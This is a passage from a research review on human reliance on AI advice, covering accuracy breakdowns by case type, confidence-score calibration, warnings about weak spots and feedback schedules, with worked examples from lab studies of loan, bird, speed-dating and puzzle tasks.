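The gain of 3.75 points is the share of applicants who are self-employed multiplied by her advantage over the model on them, or 0.25 × (70 − 55). A breakdown helps only users who can do better than the model where it is weak. If she were right about only half of the self-employed applicants, she should follow the model on them too, and the breakdown would not change any of her decisions.

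A breakdown is also easier to apply at a different workplace. At a branch where half the applicants are self-employed, the same model would be right 75% of the time. The officer can work this out from the two separate figures but not from the overall 85%.

### The cost of splitting the results

Each figure in a breakdown is based on fewer cases than the overall figure. If the officer has seen 40 outcomes, only about ten concern self-employed applicants. If the model was right on six of those, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 31% to 83%, so it could be far less accurate than she is or clearly more accurate. Even if the model scored exactly 55% on self-employed applicants, she would need to see outcomes for about 36 of them, or 144 applicants in all, before the interval excluded her own 70%.

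Splitting results into many types also creates false alarms. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on each of ten types of task, and a user sees ten results for each type. Any given type has a 5% chance of showing six or fewer correct answers, and there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will. The user may then stop following the model on a type of task where it is as accurate as on the others.

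One remedy is to pull each figure based on few cases towards the overall one, using the pooling formula from the earlier comparison of stated and observed accuracy. If the officer counts the overall 85% as worth ten cases, her estimate for self-employed applicants, where the model was right in 6 of 10 cases, becomes (8.5 + 6) ÷ 20, or 72.5%. She should then follow the model on them, though she would not if she relied on the raw 60%.

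Developers can also compute the breakdown from held-out data, where they have more cases. If 125 of 500 test cases are rare and the AI scores 55% on them, the interval is about 46% to 63%. That is precise enough to justify advising the officer to rely on her own judgment on rare cases, provided that the test cases resemble hers.

### Warnings about weak spots

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested warnings about the types of cases a model handles badly. They recruited 225 Mechanical Turk workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, naming the content of satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another used an AI described to them as 90% accurate, and a third used the same AI but also saw a warning on ten of the 30 cases. One warning, for example, was that the model was 20%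 accurate for that type of case, and another was that it confused two particular kinds of bird 80% of the time.

The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it failed mainly on two types of case.

| Cases | Number | AI's correct answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 19 | |
| Weak type A | 5 | 2 | Reviews under 50 words; cactus and house wrens |
| Weak type B | 5 | 1 | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks; two species of woodpecker |

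People given the warnings were about 14 percentage points more accurate on reviews than people working alone, and about 8 points more accurate on birds. On satellite images, where people were right about 90% of the time without help, the AI made no detectable difference. But the warnings didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks compared with the single 90% figure. Each group had only about 25 people and the margin of error was about 8 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain like the 3.75 points in the loan example.

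The warnings did work better than the overall figure for the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart on their own, but those who used the AI without warnings accepted its mistakes and did worse. Those who used it with warnings did better than those who used it without them. As in the loan example, the users were competent where the model was weak. There was no such effect for the wrens.

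On the short and excitable reviews, the warnings did not help either. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the model is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the model on ordinary reviews and reversed its answers on the short and excitable ones would have got 26 of 30 right. Copying the model every time would have got 22 right, and every group averaged less than that. People apparently needed more than an accuracy figure to realize that they should reverse the model's answers.

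Most of the improvement on reviews came from the ordinary ones, which carried no warning. On these, people in the group with warnings were about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, while those with only the overall figure were about 13 points more accurate. Cabrera and colleagues think the AI seemed more reliable on ordinary reviews because people knew which types it tended to get wrong. This is reasonable, since the AI is less likely to be wrong when there is no warning, but they do not report a significant difference between the two groups that had the AI.

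Developers may need to warn people about a model's known weaknesses before they can repair them. Cabrera and colleagues say repairs often need expensive new data and can cause failures elsewhere, so users may have to work with a known weakness for some time. They also advise keeping warnings few and short, because people start to ignore alerts that appear constantly.

### Accuracy on similar cases

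A system can instead show its accuracy on similar cases with every answer. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge from census-style data whether individuals in California earned more than $80,000 a year. A model that was 80% accurate on held-out data gave its own prediction. The researchers trained a decision tree to predict when this model would be wrong. The tree sorted individuals into groups with similar characteristics, and the researchers calculated the first model's accuracy in each group. A participant might read that the model was 80% accurate overall and 82.5% accurate for similar individuals.

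Participants did ten practice cases and then 40 more for a bonus, and after every decision they learned whether they had been right. The experiment therefore tested the figures as an addition to this feedback, not a replacement for it.

| Help from the AI | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
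| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. The gap between those two groups is 1.9 points, and the standard error of such a gap is about 1.7 points. Chance could easily have produced it, so the results do not show that local accuracy works better than an overall figure. Copying every prediction would also have scored 80%, so there is little sign that people combined their own knowledge with the model's predictions.

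The local figures changed which predictions people followed. The odds of following a correct prediction were about 2.2 times as high for people who saw local figures as for people who saw only predictions. With the overall figure alone, the odds were about 1.3 times as high.

How often participants followed wrong predictions depended on the local figure. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the model's mistakes had a local figure below 80% and half had a higher, misleading one. The results imply that a low figure reduced a typical participant's chance of following a wrong prediction from about 61% to 47%, while a high figure raised it from about 85% to 91%. The model is still wrong about some individuals in a group where its record is good, and the better the record, the less likely a user is to catch those mistakes.

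In a real product, the benefit depends on how well the groups separate right answers from wrong ones. Even with 517 nodes, the decision tree correctly classified whether the first model had made a mistake only 66% of the time. Simple types that a person can remember, such as "self-employed", may be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

In both experiments, software also selected the figure that applied to each case. An officer with a printed table of the model's results would have to recognise the type of case herself. This is easy if the form says "self-employed", or if the difference is visible, as it was between Liang and colleagues' easy and hard images. It is harder if the model does poorly on a particular combination of age, occupation and working hours.

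### Running totals

A track record can also be a running total, without any breakdown. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) asked people to run a bread shop and decide each day how many loaves to order. Demand varied at random, so a good order could lose money on a bad day. For 30 days, participants made their own estimate, saw an algorithm's recommendation and then chose between them. One group of 127 also saw the algorithm's cumulative earnings beside their own.

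These people, who saw the two totals side by side, reported more trust in the algorithm at the end than people who had only its recommendations (4.84 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale). But they followed its advice on 48.2% of days, against 45.2% for the other group, and chance could explain the difference. Only 8.5% of all participants earned more than the algorithm, and people could have earned about 10% more on average by always accepting its advice.

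The display may have taken time to work. The likelihood of following the algorithm rose by about half a percentage point more per day in the group with running totals than in the group that saw only recommendations. However, two groups that read explanations of the algorithm and saw no earnings showed almost the same relative increase. Altintas and colleagues also recruited the running-total group four months after the others, so some of the difference in trust could be due to who took part.

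Showing people past results can also fail to help them choose which advice to follow. In Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), *Engaging with AI*, 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, again after seeing an AI's suggestion, and a third time with one of six kinds of extra help. For 18 people, the help was a chart of their own and the AI's performance so far.

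Even before the extra help appeared, wrong advice from the AI led people to abandon a correct initial answer in 94 of 203 cases across all six groups. The performance chart improved accuracy, but not by a statistically significant amount. People became slightly worse at following the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong, but this change was not significant either.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the chart probably led people to rely more on the AI even when it was wrong. That is plausible, because a good overall record gives people a reason to accept every suggestion, but a group of 18 is too small to establish it. Their article is also inconsistent about trust. The results table shows a significant fall in trust among people who saw the chart, but the text attributes that fall to people who got reflective questions from the AI.

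### One system, several tasks

People who use one AI for many purposes may form a single opinion of it. To test this, Biswas and colleagues gave 240 people the same simulated assistant for checking grammar (where it was right 30% of the time), planning a day's travel (60%) and answering questions about pictures (90%). Each person did ten tasks of each kind, with the three kinds in random order. On every task, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

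People carried these estimates over from one kind of task to the next: if their final estimate on one was 10 points higher, their first estimate on the next was 3 to 4 points higher. So someone who had just estimated that the AI was right 85% of the time on pictures would start travel planning with an estimate 12 to 17 points higher than someone who had just estimated 45% on grammar. Judging by how strongly these estimates predicted people's choices, that difference would raise the odds of letting the AI plan the trip by about a quarter to a third.

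People began with higher estimates after a type of task on which the AI had actually done better. Because the order of the tasks was random, optimism cannot explain that difference, though some of this link could still reflect optimists giving high estimates everywhere.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational because they consider the tasks unrelated. That standard seems too strict. A person who knows nothing about how an assistant handles travel plans can reasonably take its skill with pictures as weak evidence that it is well built. Carry-over is a problem when it is stronger than the real connection between the tasks justifies, or when people are slow to correct it.

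They updated slowly here, at only about half the Bayesian rate. Suppose a user starts the grammar tasks expecting 70% accuracy and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten results. After the AI gets three of ten answers right, Bayes' rule would lower her estimate to (7 + 3) ÷ 20, or 50%. At half the rate, she would still expect about 60% accuracy from an AI that is right 30% of the time.

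A separate figure for each kind of task could spare her that slow correction. Biswas and colleagues recommend such displays but did not test one. They also suggest showing results from the current session, for example that 8 of 10 factual answers were found correct. That result has a confidence interval of about 49% to 94%, so the display should at least show how few answers it covers, as they also propose.

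### When a breakdown is worth having

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic theory of the value of knowing where an AI is reliable. A "jagged" system does very well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. Gans compares it to a bridge, where the pylons are questions the system can answer correctly and the spans are questions it has to answer by estimating from the nearest questions it can answer. Its answers become less reliable as the spans get longer.

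Suppose a bridge's spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so her average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she can tolerate an average of up to 6 metres, the bridge is unsafe for her, although the plain average suggests otherwise. Similarly, a test that weights every topic equally can make a system look better than it is for users who often ask about topics it handles poorly.

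We can measure the value of knowing where the pylons are by scoring each metre as 1 − (span length ÷ 6) and staying off as zero.

| Spans | Value of crossing every span | Value of crossing only the worthwhile ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 metres | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 and 4 metres | 0.43 | 0.43 |

A user who cannot see the pylons on the original bridge rightly stays off it and gains nothing, while one who can see them crosses the short spans and gains 0.13. If the number of pylons doubles, every span is worth crossing, and knowing where the pylons are no longer helps. Similarly, if the model's accuracy on self-employed applicants rose from 55% to 75%, the loan officer should follow it for every applicant, and the breakdown would no longer improve her decisions.

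In the full version of the model, the pylons are scattered at random, so some long spans always remain. By Gans's formula, perfect knowledge of local reliability helps most when the system is just good enough to use on everything. It then adds 0.34, where 1 is the benefit of a perfect answer over doing without the AI. If the number of pylons triples, it adds only 0.01. Making mistakes more harmful has the opposite effect to adding pylons, so users may still need a breakdown for medical questions even when the system is good enough to use on all casual ones.

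These values are upper limits for a real track record, because Gans assumes here that the user sees the exact reliability of each answer. A user would learn much less from a table with two or ten types. The model also relies on mathematical assumptions about how a system's knowledge is spread out, not on measurements of a real system. It does predict slow learning, which agrees with the slow updating in the delegation experiment, but for a different reason. Even an ideal learner needs a lot of experience to find out where a system works if tasks vary in many ways and reliability changes sharply between similar ones.

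### Sorting tasks for chatbots and agents

Requests to a general-purpose AI are harder to sort than a bank's applicants, whose employment categories already exist on the bank's forms. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) contrasts older automated systems, which had a fixed set of possible actions, with AI agents, which carry out vague instructions over an open-ended range of tasks. "Plan my trip" might involve comparing prices, reading a visa rule and booking a hotel, and an agent could be good at only two of these. Gans also points out that a small change in wording can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake, so an AI may be much more reliable on one request than on another that a user would put in the same category.

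Someone also has to decide what counts as success. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that open-ended tasks have no single correct answer and that success depends on context. It proposes checking whether users achieved their goals, partly by following up later. A track record built this way would take longer to compile than a count of correct predictions and would depend on users reporting back.

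Even an accurate breakdown would not show how much harm a mistake would do. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes a study in which students used an agent for tasks that differed in privacy, severity and reversibility. In one task, the agent searched a folder for a tuition deadline, and in another it wrote and sent an email to a professor. If the agent succeeded at both tasks 90% of the time, a student could reasonably let it search unsupervised but still want to read every email before it was sent.

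## Can a confidence score on each answer take the place of feedback?

A track record gives the loan officer one figure for all self-employed applicants, but a confidence score might be 92% for an established plumber and 58% for a new café owner. If she could trust these scores, she would know which predictions to doubt.

### When scores are calibrated

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so about 80 of 100 answers marked 80% should be correct. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather model that forecasts rain with 90% probability on days when it rains only 70% of the time. Such scores are overconfident, which is common in modern neural networks. Scores that are too low are underconfident.

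Calibrated scores can be useless for deciding which answers to trust. An AI that is right 80% of the time and scores every answer 80% is perfectly calibrated, but a user learns nothing from its scores beyond its overall accuracy. Suppose another AI, also right on 80 of 100 answers, gives 60 of them a score of 90% (54 are right) and the other 40 a score of 65% (26 are right). A user who is right 70% of the time on both groups does best by following the AI on the 60 and keeping her own answers on the 40, which gets her 54 + 28 = 82 right.

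If the AI marked those 40 answers 75% and still got only 26 right, she would follow it on everything and get 80. Overconfidence of 10 points on fewer than half the answers would cancel the whole benefit of the scores. Researchers often summarise such errors as the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by score and averages the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average score and share correct)

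The calibration error here is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10, or 4 percentage points. Developers reduce it by adjusting the scores using cases with known outcomes, so a bank can calibrate its model only on the applicants it accepted.

### Higher scores change beliefs more than decisions

In Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment, half the workers saw confidence scores between 50% and 80% beside the model's predictions, and the other half saw scores between 80% and 100% beside the same predictions. After each task, workers estimated the chance that the prediction was right. Their only feedback was the summary screen.

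Higher scores made workers more likely to believe the predictions. The effect (Cohen's *d*) was 0.72 or 0.47 before the summary screen, depending on which set of predictions workers saw, and 0.56 after it. The 0.72 corresponds to a rise of about 7 percentage points in the estimated chance that a prediction was right. Unlike higher accuracy figures, higher scores did not reliably make workers follow the predictions more often, before or after the screen. They also did not raise reported trust in the model.

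Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also suggest anchoring as a possible explanation. Workers had just read a score between 0 and 1 when they gave their own estimate on the same scale, so they may have stayed close to that score without being persuaded by it. Or workers may switch only when their belief passes some threshold. Someone who needs to be 75% sure of the model's answer will not switch if her belief rises only from 60% to 67%. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

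It also compares people who saw only high scores with people who saw only low ones, so it does not test the main purpose of confidence scores, which is to help one person treat a 95% answer differently from a 55% answer. And for three of the four models that made the predictions, the scores were only weakly related to whether the answers were right.

Evidence on scores that vary from answer to answer is mixed. In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people trusted predictions more when the score was above 80% and doubted them when it was below 60%, but this did not improve the decisions they made with the AI. In a study by Behzad and colleagues, people did better with confidence scores than alone, though they also got feedback after every decision. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its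 answer, but explanations that pointed to evidence in the question raised appropriate switching by 12%.

### Following scores without knowing the outcomes

People can follow confidence labels closely even when the labels are almost worthless. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 five-option logic puzzles. After answering each one, participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answers. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Participants were not told how well the labels matched its accuracy, and they got no feedback on outcomes.

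Fregosi and colleagues call advice calibrated when a right answer has a high confidence label or a wrong answer has a low one, and miscalibrated when the labels are reversed. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated advice, but by only 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated advice.

This definition is stricter than the usual one, which applies to many answers together. If an AI gives 100 answers a confidence of 30% each, about 30 of them should be right, and those 30 are not calibration errors. The comparison mainly shows that people follow confident advice. By a rough conversion of the published odds ratios, people who began with the right answer switched to a wrong suggestion about a third of the time when the confidence label was high, and about one time in seven when it was low. People who began with a wrong answer adopted a right suggestion a little over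 60% of the time with a high label and less than 20% of the time with a low one.

Eight puzzles had calibrated advice, seven had miscalibrated advice and the other five had the middle label. The high and low labels therefore matched whether the advice was correct on eight of those 15 puzzles, barely more often than chance. Participants rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful, and Fregosi and colleagues think participants may have sensed the difference. Participants could also have checked some suggestions against the puzzle. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the 18-point gap may come from differences in difficulty.

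Two other experiments used smaller calibration errors. People decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its confidence scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants judged 10 practice photographs and then 30 that counted. They got no feedback on those 30.

In the first of these experiments, people got no feedback during practice either, and they had trouble noticing that the scores were too high or too low. Overconfident scores led them to accept more wrong answers, and underconfident scores led them to reject more right ones. In the other experiment, participants read before practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and then learned the right answer to each practice photograph. Most of them recognised when the scores were too high or too low. But they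 also trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were just as accurate, and rejected more of the correct ones. Using the AI raised accuracy by 12.5 points with calibrated scores, 8 points with overconfident scores and 7 points with underconfident ones. None of these gains differed significantly from the gain without the warning and feedback.

People probably learned that the scores were wrong mainly from the written warning, because ten practice photographs were too few to show it. An AI with an average score of 80% should get eight of ten right, and this one got seven. If answers marked 80% are really right 70% of the time, a user needs about 62 outcomes before the 95% confidence interval excludes 80%. The warning still left people to work out what to do about the errors, so showing them corrected scores might have been more useful.

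### Learning to correct the scores

With feedback on every answer, people can quickly learn to correct for bad confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and a confidence score. In each of 50 rounds, participants judged whether the AI was right, then immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could rely only on the scores and the feedback.

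The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence scores differed. With the standard scores, the best rule was to believe answers scored above 50%. The best cut-off was 75% with overconfident scores and 25% with underconfident ones. In the fourth group, low scores marked the right answers.

| Scores | Correct judgments, first 10 answers | Correct judgments, last 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
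| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People almost completely corrected for overconfident and underconfident scores. Reversed scores were harder to correct for, and 44% of the people who saw them failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 answers.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*):

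log-odds of believed accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the score

Here *b* is a person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly she responds to its scores. According to this model, a typical person in the overconfident group started out treating a score of 60% as about a 70% chance of being right. By the end, she had learned to distrust middling scores and treated 60% as about a 32% chance, but she still treated 80% as about an 88% chance.

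After each answer, the model changes *b* by a learning rate multiplied by a prediction error:

prediction error = outcome − believed accuracy

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model changes *w* using the same error, multiplied by the log-odds of the score. A user who never learns the outcome has no prediction error, so in this model neither number changes, however many scores she reads. Li and Steyvers say only that learning would probably be harder if feedback were late or missing.

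Their scores were also unusually informative. Someone who knew the best rule could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, so participants learned a lot from each outcome. Nizri and colleagues used scores from real data, and people hardly noticed whether the scores were calibrated. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and saw predictions of repayment. Everyone saw the outcome after each of 20 cases and then had to recall both the prediction and the outcome.

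Calibration cut the average error in the scores from 9 percentage points to under 1 for rain, and from 6 to under 1 for loans. This did not detectably change how much people trusted the model or how closely their decisions tracked its scores. Errors of 6 or 9 points are almost impossible to notice in 20 cases. But people gave the lowest trust ratings to a version whose scores were unrelated to the outcomes, so feedback helped them notice a complete failure.

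People's decisions followed confidence scores more closely when Nizri and colleagues exaggerated the scores. According to prospect theory, people treat a stated 90% as if it were about 80%, so the researchers displayed roughly 90% when the calibrated score was 80%. They measured how closely decisions followed the scores, not whether the decisions were good. They cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which exaggerated confidence did improve people's accuracy. But a user who checks the displayed scores against outcomes will find them overconfident.

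Discovering that confidence scores are misleading can make people trust an AI too little later. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people judge whether an AI had answered 60 made-up questions correctly and bet up to 10 cents on each judgment. They saw the result each time. For one group, the answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong but had scores of at least 70%. That group later bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group without the bad run. They also earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2, although the scores had become as informative as before. Five correct answers with low scores did less harm. Feedback helps people adjust to scores that are consistently too high or too low, but it can also make them overreact when the bias is temporary.

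### Checking an adviser against one's own judgment

People can still learn something about an adviser's reliability without feedback. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 people judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. Four virtual human advisers then gave their opinions, saying either "I think" or "I'm sure". Half the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback. Both groups learned to tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, and well-calibrated advisers from badly calibrated ones.

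The explanation Pescetelli and Yeung propose is that people use their own confidence in place of feedback. If a user is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 66% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. On questions where she is 95% likely to be right, she will agree with them 86% and 59% of the time. She therefore learns much more about an adviser from disagreements on questions she feels sure of than from disagreements in general. She can also judge the adviser's confidence by noticing how often it is sure of an answer that she is sure is wrong.

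This method fails when the user and the adviser make the same mistakes, because the user then takes their shared errors as evidence that the adviser is good. A loan officer and a model trained on her bank's past decisions, for example, might share many errors. The method also works only if the user's own confidence is informative. People in the city experiment, who were right on 65% of photographs without help, struggled to detect 10-point errors in the AI's scores.

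### What scores do to people's own confidence

Confidence scores can also change how sure people are of themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that users' self-confidence moves towards the confidence an AI displays. A user can then misjudge whether she or the AI is more likely to be right, even when the scores are accurate.

The same tendency can help people who are too sure of themselves. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. For the first 100 images, they saw the true answer after each estimate. For the next 100, they saw an AI's prediction instead. They knew the AI was about 94% accurate, and they saw a summary of their own performance every 50 images. They then judged 180 images with no AI and no feedback.

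All three groups used the same AI. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw calibrated probabilities, which were therefore more extreme, and the third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, roughly a drop in the typical gap from 25 percentage points to 20.

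These people had learned to be less extreme in general, but they did not become better than the other groups at telling the two kinds of cell apart or at recognising which images they should be less sure about. A less overconfident user might be better at deciding when to keep her own answer. The experiment did not test this, because participants never had to decide whether to follow the AI. If they had, the cautious scores could have led them to reject answers that were very probably right.

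## Can occasional feedback rounds stand in for feedback on every answer?

A bank that wants to check its model's confidence scores has to collect repayment outcomes, and it could also show those outcomes to its loan officers. Loans take months or years to go bad, so the results would arrive in batches. An officer might learn once a quarter how many of the model's last 100 predictions were correct, but not which ones.

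### One screen instead of none

Without feedback, people judge an AI partly by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin showed this in a speed-dating experiment with 301 Mechanical Turk workers. In a pilot study, people had felt sure of their answers about all 20 couples used in the first phase. Most were right about 14 couples and wrong about the other six.

Each worker used one of three models, which matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the 20 couples. Each model was right on 14 couples. The 100% model made the same six mistakes as the majority. The 40% model was right on those six couples but wrong on six others that the majority had judged correctly.

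In the second phase, the three models gave identical answers about ten couples that people found hard to judge. Workers followed a model more if it had agreed with them more often before. The difference in switching between the 40% and 100% models was 0.49 (Cohen's *d*). The pattern was the same whether the model's answer was right or wrong. Workers also guessed that a model was more accurate if it had agreed with them more.

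Workers judged the models by agreement and so preferred the less useful one. A worker who always answered like the majority would never have disagreed with the 100% model, so it could not have raised her score above 14 out of 20. She would have disagreed with the 40% model 12 times, and could have got all 20 right by switching to its answer in the right six cases.

Another 466 workers then judged the same couples, but between the phases they saw the model's score, which was 50% or 80%. Those who saw 80% followed the model more in the second phase, with effect sizes (*d*) of 0.32 for switching and 0.39 for agreement. How often the model had agreed with them no longer had a detectable overall effect.

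Part of the reason may be that Lu and Yin varied agreement less this time, from 50% to 80%. If the narrower range halved agreement's effect on switching, an experiment of this size would have missed that effect about one time in four. But agreement also seemed to have a different effect once workers knew the score. Among workers who saw a score of 80%, those who had disagreed more often with the model followed it slightly more. That difference was not significant by itself, but the effect of agreement differed significantly between the two scores.

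Lu and Yin suggest that these workers began to doubt themselves, and the arithmetic supports this. If a worker disagreed with the model on 10 of 20 yes-or-no questions and then learns that it got 16 right, she must have got between 6 and 14 right herself. If she disagreed with it on only four, she got between 12 and 20 right. Few people would work this out, but a worker who has often disagreed with a model can easily suspect that she is bad at the task when she learns that the model is good at it.

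This screen showed the model's score without the worker's own. The midpoint screens in the other speed-dating studies always showed both, so it was unclear whether the model's score would matter by itself. Lu and Yin found that it does, though perhaps less than when both scores are shown. Their result works out to a *d* of about 0.11 for every 10 points of observed accuracy. The equivalent figures from Rechkemmer and Yin are 0.19 for observed accuracy, with both scores shown, and 0.06 for stated accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different couples.

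### Summaries after every block

Liang and colleagues found little sign that regular summaries do more than a single screen can. In their moving-dots experiment, students viewed six blocks of 80 images and could ask a 70% accurate algorithm for help. After each block, some students saw a summary of their own scores on easy and hard images and how many times they had asked for help. The others just took a break.

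The summaries had no overall effect on how often students asked, but practice on hard images with feedback on every answer raised requests on those images from 30% to 40%.

The summaries may even have discouraged students who had practised only on easy images from asking for help. These students asked for help on 15% of all images if they saw summaries and 24% if they did not. Among students who had also practised on hard images, the figures were 27% and 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. Liang and colleagues suggest that the first group used the summaries to follow their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm, whose score the summaries did not include.

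In their next experiment, with 65 students, every summary also showed that the algorithm had got about 70% of both easy and hard images right. About half the students read a hint saying that nobody in the previous experiment had scored above 65% on the hard images, and that students could get 70% of those images right by using the algorithm. After each block, these students saw how many percentage points they would have gained with this strategy.

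Students given the hint asked for help on 56% of hard images, and students without it asked on 47%, which is not a significant difference. The two groups got 65% and 63% of those images right. They would have got about 70% right if they had asked every time and accepted the answer.

The payment scheme may explain some of this restraint. Students had to beat 65% on hard images in only two of the six blocks to earn the full bonus, and 50 of the 65 earned it. Requests on hard images also rose from block to block, so the summaries may have had a gradual effect. Every student saw the algorithm's score, so the experiment cannot show how much difference the score made.

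### Getting people to take in the results

People can look at a summary without absorbing it. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) asked people to play lawyers and predict whether prospective jurors, who were real respondents to an American survey, would support assisted suicide for the terminally ill. On each case, participants could click to see a statistical equation's prediction. They knew the equation had been right 77% of the time on the data used to build it. It was right 74% of the time on new cases.

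Participants first judged 60 or 120 jurors with different kinds of feedback, then another 60 without feedback. The table shows what they did for those last 60.

| Experiment | Feedback in or after the first block | Share of cases where people looked at the equation | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 43% | 65% |
| 1 | On every answer | 30% | 65% |
| 2 | On every answer | 29% | 67% |
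| 2 | On every answer, plus a feedback round | 26% | 67% |
| 2 | On every answer, plus a question every 40 cases | 39% | 67% |
| 2 | On every answer, plus both | 48% | 68% |
| 3 | None | 48% | 64% |
| 3 | A feedback round with questions to answer from memory | 68% | 68% |

Feedback on every answer did not make people use the equation more. The detailed feedback round in the second experiment did not help either. It showed people their accuracy and average confidence overall, on cases where they had agreed with the equation, and on cases where they had disagreed. Every 40 cases, they were asked whether they had been right at least half the time when they differed from the equation. This made them look at the equation more often, but their accuracy hardly changed.

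The feedback round in the third experiment worked. People saw a graph of their accuracy and average confidence over 60 cases, then had to enter both numbers from memory and state how far they should adjust their confidence. They could look back at the graph, but could not continue until every entry was correct. Afterwards they consulted the equation more, agreed with it on 87% of cases instead of 78%, and were right 4 percentage points more often.

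The questions from memory may be only part of the reason. Participants in the second experiment had already seen the results of 120 separate judgments, so they had less to learn from a feedback round. Those in the third had received no feedback before their round.

In this round, people saw only their own results, because they did not get the equation until the final block. They could compare their score only with the stated 77%. The experiment therefore supports the suggestion that designers who have only a stated figure should test users first and show them their scores. But users may ignore their scores unless they have to do something with them. Even this group would have gained another 6 points by copying the equation every time.

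Sieck and Arkes argue that people neglected the equation because they were overconfident. At the end of the first experiment, they asked people how often they had been right when they and the equation disagreed. Those who had received no feedback said 61% on average, and those who had learned the results of 120 cases said 49%. The true figure was about 25% in both groups.

Davis and Kottemann (1995) found a larger effect from a more direct comparison in *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task*. They offered 157 people a simple rule's recommendations for planning a factory's production. Some received summary feedback comparing their results with what they would have achieved by using the rule. This group came to see the rule as more useful, followed it substantially more and performed better.

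Other participants read a description of the rule's benefits, which is similar to a stated accuracy figure. The description also increased use of the rule, but it improved performance only among people who did not get the summary feedback. Davis and Kottemann recommend such descriptions mainly when summary feedback is not feasible.

The students with the hint in Liang and colleagues' experiment saw a similar comparison but responded much less than the production planners did. They also had less to gain: the planners did far worse than their rule when they had no summaries or descriptions, while the students would have gained 5 to 7 points on half of the images by following the algorithm.

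### Feedback on every answer is an imperfect standard

Feedback on every answer sometimes does not work well, and in those cases occasional rounds are not a poor substitute for it. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to judge from three grades whether a student had earned honours. Participants had a rule that was right 70% of the time, which was to answer yes if the student had two or more A's. Some also read that most people cannot beat 70% and that those who try do a lot worse. Most participants still departed from the rule and scored lower than it would have. They departed from it more often when they received feedback.

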